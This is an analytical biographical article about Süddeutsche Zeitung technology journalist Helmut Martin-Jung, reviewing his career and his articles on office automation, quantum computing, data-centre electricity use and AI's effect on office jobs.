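# Helmut Martin-Jung and his technology reporting for the Süddeutsche Zeitung

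## His career and his work at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Helmut Martin-Jung is a German journalist who has written for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a national daily based in Munich, since 1984. He ran its online edition in the early 2000s and then returned to the printed paper to cover technology. From November 2013 he did this as an editor on the business desk.

Martin-Jung is one of several reporters who have covered technology for the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), and he took up the beat before his colleagues Jannis Brühl and Max Muth. The paper dates from 1945. It sold 447,328 copies a day in the first quarter of 2000 and 420,337 in the same quarter of 2013, according to the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Die Auflagenentwicklung der SZ*, a set of tables on the paper's circulation and staff. The tables name the heads of the foreign, domestic, business, culture, Bavarian and local desks up to about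 2013, but list no technology desk. The SZ has since had a team called "Money, Work, Tech", which covers digital affairs and finance. Medientage München's *Jannis Brühl*, an undated speaker profile from a media industry conference, lists Brühl as its leader and says he had by then written about AI and large technology companies for the SZ for ten years. Muth has covered digital affairs there since 2018, on subjects from ransomware to the ethics of AI, according to Journalismfund Europe's *Max Muth*.

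Nearly everything known about Martin-Jung's career comes from one paragraph in the Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg's *Digitaler Wandel* (2015), the programme for a digitalisation congress that the state government planned for 17 July 2015 in Karlsruhe. An events company belonging to the SZ's publisher organised the congress, so the paragraph probably came from Martin-Jung or the paper. It is therefore a good source for dates and job titles, but hardly an independent one.

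He studied political science, modern German literature and musicology at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. According to the programme, he "schreibt seit 1984" (has been writing since 1984) for the SZ, which could describe either a freelance contributor or a member of staff. He was 54 in July 2015, so he was in his early twenties when he began.

In 1994 Martin-Jung was chosen to oversee the introduction of a new editorial system, the software in which a newspaper's staff write and edit articles and lay out pages. The biography connects this with his long-standing interest in technical innovations. At the start of 2000 he moved to the online edition as *Chef vom Dienst*, the editor who manages day-to-day production, and in 2001 he became its chief editor.

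Martin-Jung returned to the printed paper in 2007. His biography does not say outright that he was chief editor of the online edition until then, but the dates of the next known chief editor fit. The Historisches Lexikon Bayerns lists Hans-Jürgen Jakobs, previously head of the media desk, in the post from 2007 to 2010. *Süddeutsche Zeitung bläst zur Online-Offensive*, an undated report in the marketing trade magazine W&V, says Jakobs was taking over "ab sofort" (with immediate effect), shortly before a website redesign due that December. Since Jakobs led the media desk until 2006, the handover was most likely at the end of that year. The publisher also told W&V that it would enlarge the online newsroom considerably over the following weeks, so if Martin-Jung did stay in charge until the handover, he ran a much smaller operation than the one planned under Jakobs.

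After returning to print, he covered technical subjects for several desks, which the biography does not name, before joining the business desk in November 2013. He was working there at the time of the Karlsruhe congress, an invitation-only event for up to 300 people, mainly company executives. The programme lists him as moderator of one of four parallel afternoon forums, on "Industrie 4.0", the German term for connecting factory machinery and production processes through digital networks. The speakers were Wolfram Burgard, a professor of autonomous intelligent systems at the University of Freiburg; Bertram Kandziora, chief executive of the toolmaker Stihl; a sales manager from Siemens; and the regional chairman of the mechanical engineering association VDMA. They were to discuss how mid-sized firms were preparing for networked production, which business processes offered the best prospects,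 and what government and industry had to do to keep Germany competitive.

The biography includes no journalistic training, no employer before the SZ, no date for a staff contract and no awards or jury work. It also leaves a gap between 1984 and 1994. His career after July 2015 is undocumented, so it is unclear whether he still works at the paper.

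## What his articles cover and what they say about artificial intelligence

The Süddeutsche Zeitung's special edition *Ziel Zero* (2022) reprints five articles under Martin-Jung's name. Four of them, first published between March 2018 and July 2020, cover office automation software, quantum computers, data centres' electricity use, and artificial intelligence in office work. The fifth traces Europe's efforts to catch up in quantum computing.

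The edition is an advertising publication that the SZ's publisher produced with the IT company Atos. In a foreword, Udo Littke, who runs Atos in Germany and Central Europe, promotes its projects in cloud services, quantum computing and sustainable digital business. The reprinted journalism runs alongside unsigned pieces on quantum computing, office automation and working from home, the last of which uses Atos's own marketing manager as its expert. The four dated articles had all appeared in the ordinary paper first, and nothing suggests that Atos was involved in them. But someone chose them to suit a sponsor, so they don't show how often Martin-Jung wrote about AI or whether he wrote about it more over time.

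The articles give some idea of his range. He covered the IT business in a 2018 profile of the software company Another Monday and in a July 2020 article that opens with the head of the IT services firm Datagroup. In March 2020 he wrote about the internet, following a web search to the data centre that answers it. AI is the main subject of the July 2020 article and a side topic in two others. None of the articles is about gadgets that readers might buy, although one of the short author's notes describes his coverage as ranging from the supercomputers that calculate the weather forecast to the phones on which people look it up. He was still writing for the business pages in 2022. A press-monitoring record lists Martin-Jung (2022) under the business desk on page 18 of the SZ of 10 March, but doesn't give the subject.

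All four notes describe him as fascinated by digitalisation and artificial intelligence. His positions on them are harder to find, because none of the four articles is labelled as commentary. In the contents list, his colleague Andrian Kreye "comments" on the global race for quantum computers, while Martin-Jung "shows" and "traces". Verb forms offer some help in telling Martin-Jung's own claims from those he is passing on, because journalists writing in German usually put reported speech into the subjunctive.

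### Office robots and quantum computers

The earliest article, "Langweilen darf sich der Roboter" (roughly, "Let the robot be bored"), dates from 28 March 2018. It profiles the company Another Monday and draws on a conversation with its founder, Hans Martens, a Dutchman who had spent 20 years in senior banking jobs. The company sells robotic process automation, which uses programs to operate other programs. Many firms depend on dozens of old, custom-built systems that they cannot easily replace. A software robot fills in the forms in those systems much as a clerk would, without changing the systems themselves. Martens told Martin-Jung that the method mattered more than the software, because office routines often grow out of habit and a firm should work out what a process ought to be before automating it. At Deutsche Telekom, Another Monday's first large German customer, the robots checked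 whether several fault reports came from the same area. If so, a main line might be broken, and Telekom could avoid sending several technicians to the same place.

Martin-Jung asked whether Martens had a guilty conscience about jobs. Martens replied that more than 1,200 of the robots were in use and that no customer had laid anyone off. At most, he said, firms had taken work back from outsourcing companies. It is a pity that Martin-Jung did not follow up, because people at the outsourcing companies lost that work. Martens's claim covers the customers' own staff at best, and Martin-Jung quoted no customer or employee to confirm even that. Martens also conceded that full automation was rare, though the software often reached 90 to 95 per cent.

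AI comes up only at the end, as a product that most firms could not yet use. Martens said they lacked training data, the large sets of examples from which a system learns. Martin-Jung added, apparently in his own voice, that AI was a buzzword people used all the time. Lack of data has since become a smaller problem, because a firm can now start with a language model already trained on vast amounts of text instead of building one from its own records.

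"Das Superhirn" ("The Superbrain"), published in the weekend edition of 18 and 19 January 2020, is a long feature about quantum computing that briefly mentions AI twice. Martin-Jung had visited IBM's research centre in Rüschlikon, near Zurich. He starts from the slowing of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one and a half to two years, and writes that doubling now took closer to three. Alessandro Curioni, who ran the IBM centre, complained that hardware had stopped improving just when there were machines to advance AI research. Federico Carminati, a physicist at the particle physics laboratory Cern, needed a hundredfold increase in computing power by 2030 to process his data. Both hoped that quantum computers would help.

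Martin-Jung explained quantum computers through their basic unit, the qubit, which can hold a mixture of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit holds one or the other. A system of n qubits has 2ⁿ basic states, so each added qubit doubles the number. Heike Riel, another IBM physicist, told him that 275 qubits have more such states than the universe has atoms. This is consistent with the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms, since 2²⁷⁵ is about 6 × 10⁸². Martin-Jung wrote that each qubit therefore doubles the computing power, "at least theoretically". The qualification is necessary because a measurement returns only one of the states, and a quantum computer is faster only on problems for which someone has found an algorithm that exploits the mixture.

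He acknowledged the practical obstacles. The quantum computers of early 2020 had 80 qubits or fewer, worked only near absolute zero, and could keep their qubits acting together for about 100 microseconds. A useful computer with a few thousand qubits might need hundreds of thousands more just to correct errors. He then brought up AI again, this time as a warning. AI researchers had several times thought they were close to their goal, but progress stalled and funding dried up in what the field calls AI winters. He mainly blamed inflated expectations, which made the progress they had made look like failure, and reported that some researchers feared the same for quantum computing.

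He himself judged that the world urgently needed another leap in computing power, but that success was by no means certain and wide use might be decades away. This was a sober view for a feature in which at least four of the seven people he interviewed worked for IBM, which sells quantum computers. Curioni's worry about AI has not come true. The industry found its computing power in very large numbers of conventional machines. In September 2026, Germany's international broadcaster DW reported in *Are data centers really bad for the planet?* that data centres were multiplying to meet the demand for AI.

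### The electricity behind a web search

Martin-Jung had written about those data centres in "Der große Hunger" ("The Great Hunger") on 11 March 2020. This explanatory article contains the clearest opinions of the four. It begins with someone typing "Gut Pizza essen" into a search engine. The phrase means "eat good pizza", but Essen is also a city, so the search engine has to work out whether the user wants a nearby restaurant, a restaurant in Essen or a recipe. Dozens or even hundreds of servers may help with the answer. Martin-Jung asked whether the growth in such traffic had caused a matching rise in electricity use.

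The main evidence came from a study in *Science* by the environmental scientist Eric Masanet and colleagues. Data centres' electricity use rose by almost half between 2005 and 2010, then grew much less than expected, although the amount of computing increased enormously. Newer chips needed less energy, servers used less while idle, and operators ran several virtual servers on one physical machine. Some operators also built in cold regions, where outside air could cool the servers.

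Two figures in this article are doubtful. Martin-Jung wrote that the servers' energy consumption fell by a factor of four after 2010, and a few lines later that data centres' consumption had not risen as much as people assumed. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the factor of four describes the energy used for each computation rather than the servers' total. He also wrote that Google's users make 4.5 billion searches a minute, but he almost certainly meant million, because the larger figure would require every person on Earth to search about once every two minutes, day and night. The reprint still has the figure, uncorrected. Neither slip affects his main point, that efficiency had largely kept pace with demand during the 2010s.

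Martin-Jung added that the networks carrying the data, especially mobile networks, used considerably more electricity than the data centres. The calculations relied on rough estimates because operators did not have to report how much electricity they used. In his view, requiring them to do so would be an important step. Operators had their own reasons to save energy, he wrote, but it would still be good to know how much the cloud consumed, and that amount seemed unlikely to fall soon. He thought people should not use the cloud carelessly, just as they should fly less and eat less meat, but he insisted that large cloud centres were far better than the small, inefficient ones they replaced.

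This is the only regulation he argued for in the four articles, and it concerns electricity; he took no position on rules for AI itself. The EU has since adopted a rule of this kind in its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires operators of data centres above a certain size to publish their energy use.

The article does not mention AI, and that absence dates it more than anything else. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) now attributes a rapid rise in data centres' electricity demand to the breakthrough of AI, and says their share of world consumption has grown more than expected. In Ireland, data centres used more than 20 per cent of metered electricity in 2023. DW also points to the strain on water supplies, which Martin-Jung did not discuss. His account of the 2010s was reasonable, but he was right to be cautious about future demand, since a reader who took that account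 as a forecast would have been wrong.

### AI as a colleague

"Kollege KI" ("Colleague AI"), of 21 July 2020, is the latest of the four articles and the only one with AI in the headline. The pandemic prompted the article. Max Schaber, the head of Datagroup, described a flood of requests in spring 2020 from customers who quickly wanted their employees set up to work from home. Martin-Jung asked what would remain of this after the pandemic, and whether AI threatened millions of office jobs. The introduction under the headline gives the experts' answer that AI will change jobs more than it abolishes them.

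Besides Schaber, he interviewed three researchers. Sabine Pfeiffer, a sociologist of work at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, expected digitalisation to affect administrative work most, because there was more left to gain there than in production. Dietmar Harhoff, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, agreed that factories were already close to the limit. Nearly everything in the article that is specifically about AI came from Terry Gregory, an economist at the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA) in Bonn. He said that AI reached non-routine work for the first time and made decisions that people had thought impossible to automate, but that it would not arrive "like a tornado".

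Gregory distinguished between jobs and tasks, since a new technology usually takes over only some of the tasks in an occupation. If software evaluates X-ray images, a radiologist spends less time on them and can, in the best case, talk more with patients. Gregory thought higher productivity could even lead to more jobs in the EU. Workers would have to be flexible and retrain constantly, and older workers and people with learning difficulties could easily fall behind.

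Pfeiffer was less reassuring than the introduction suggests. She said the dramatic forecasts of job losses had a weak basis. Martin-Jung attributed these forecasts to researchers in the English-speaking world without naming any; the best known came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who in 2013 put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation. But Pfeiffer added that losing tasks within an occupation can also affect the labour market, and that studies had little or no data on tasks. Hardly anyone had researched office work since the late 1980s, she said. Sometimes the work moves to someone else. Engineers told her that 30 to 50 per cent of their work was not really engineering; they were doing what typists used to do. She also described American employers who recorded every keystroke of people working from home and took a screenshot every 30 seconds, and said such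 data could help identify what else to automate.

If the research is as thin as Pfeiffer and Harhoff said, the comforting forecasts are weakened as well as the frightening ones. Harhoff told Martin-Jung that there was not yet a serious study of how digitalisation was changing the demand for labour. Gregory's argument about tasks explains how jobs could survive automation but not how many will, which depends on how many tasks the software takes over and whether employers find other work for the people who did them. Martin-Jung did not press the point. He ended with Harhoff, who saw a race between machines and the education system, praised how German employers and unions worked together on training, and concluded that the country could manage the change well.

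This article is much better sourced than the 2018 profile, since three of the four people interviewed had no software to sell. It also treats AI as a matter of work and social policy, whereas the profile treated it as a product that firms could not yet use. That difference may owe as much to the people he interviewed as to any change in his own thinking. In his own voice, he suggested only that the next wave of digitalisation might come in the office rather than the factory. Much of the article is about video calls and working from home, although the headline uses the more striking term AI.

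"Kollege KI" appeared more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made software that writes text and code on request an everyday office tool. Gregory's example of AI in 2020 was a system that helps one profession with one kind of image. Economists have since studied AI's effect on employment in some detail, and they still disagree about it.
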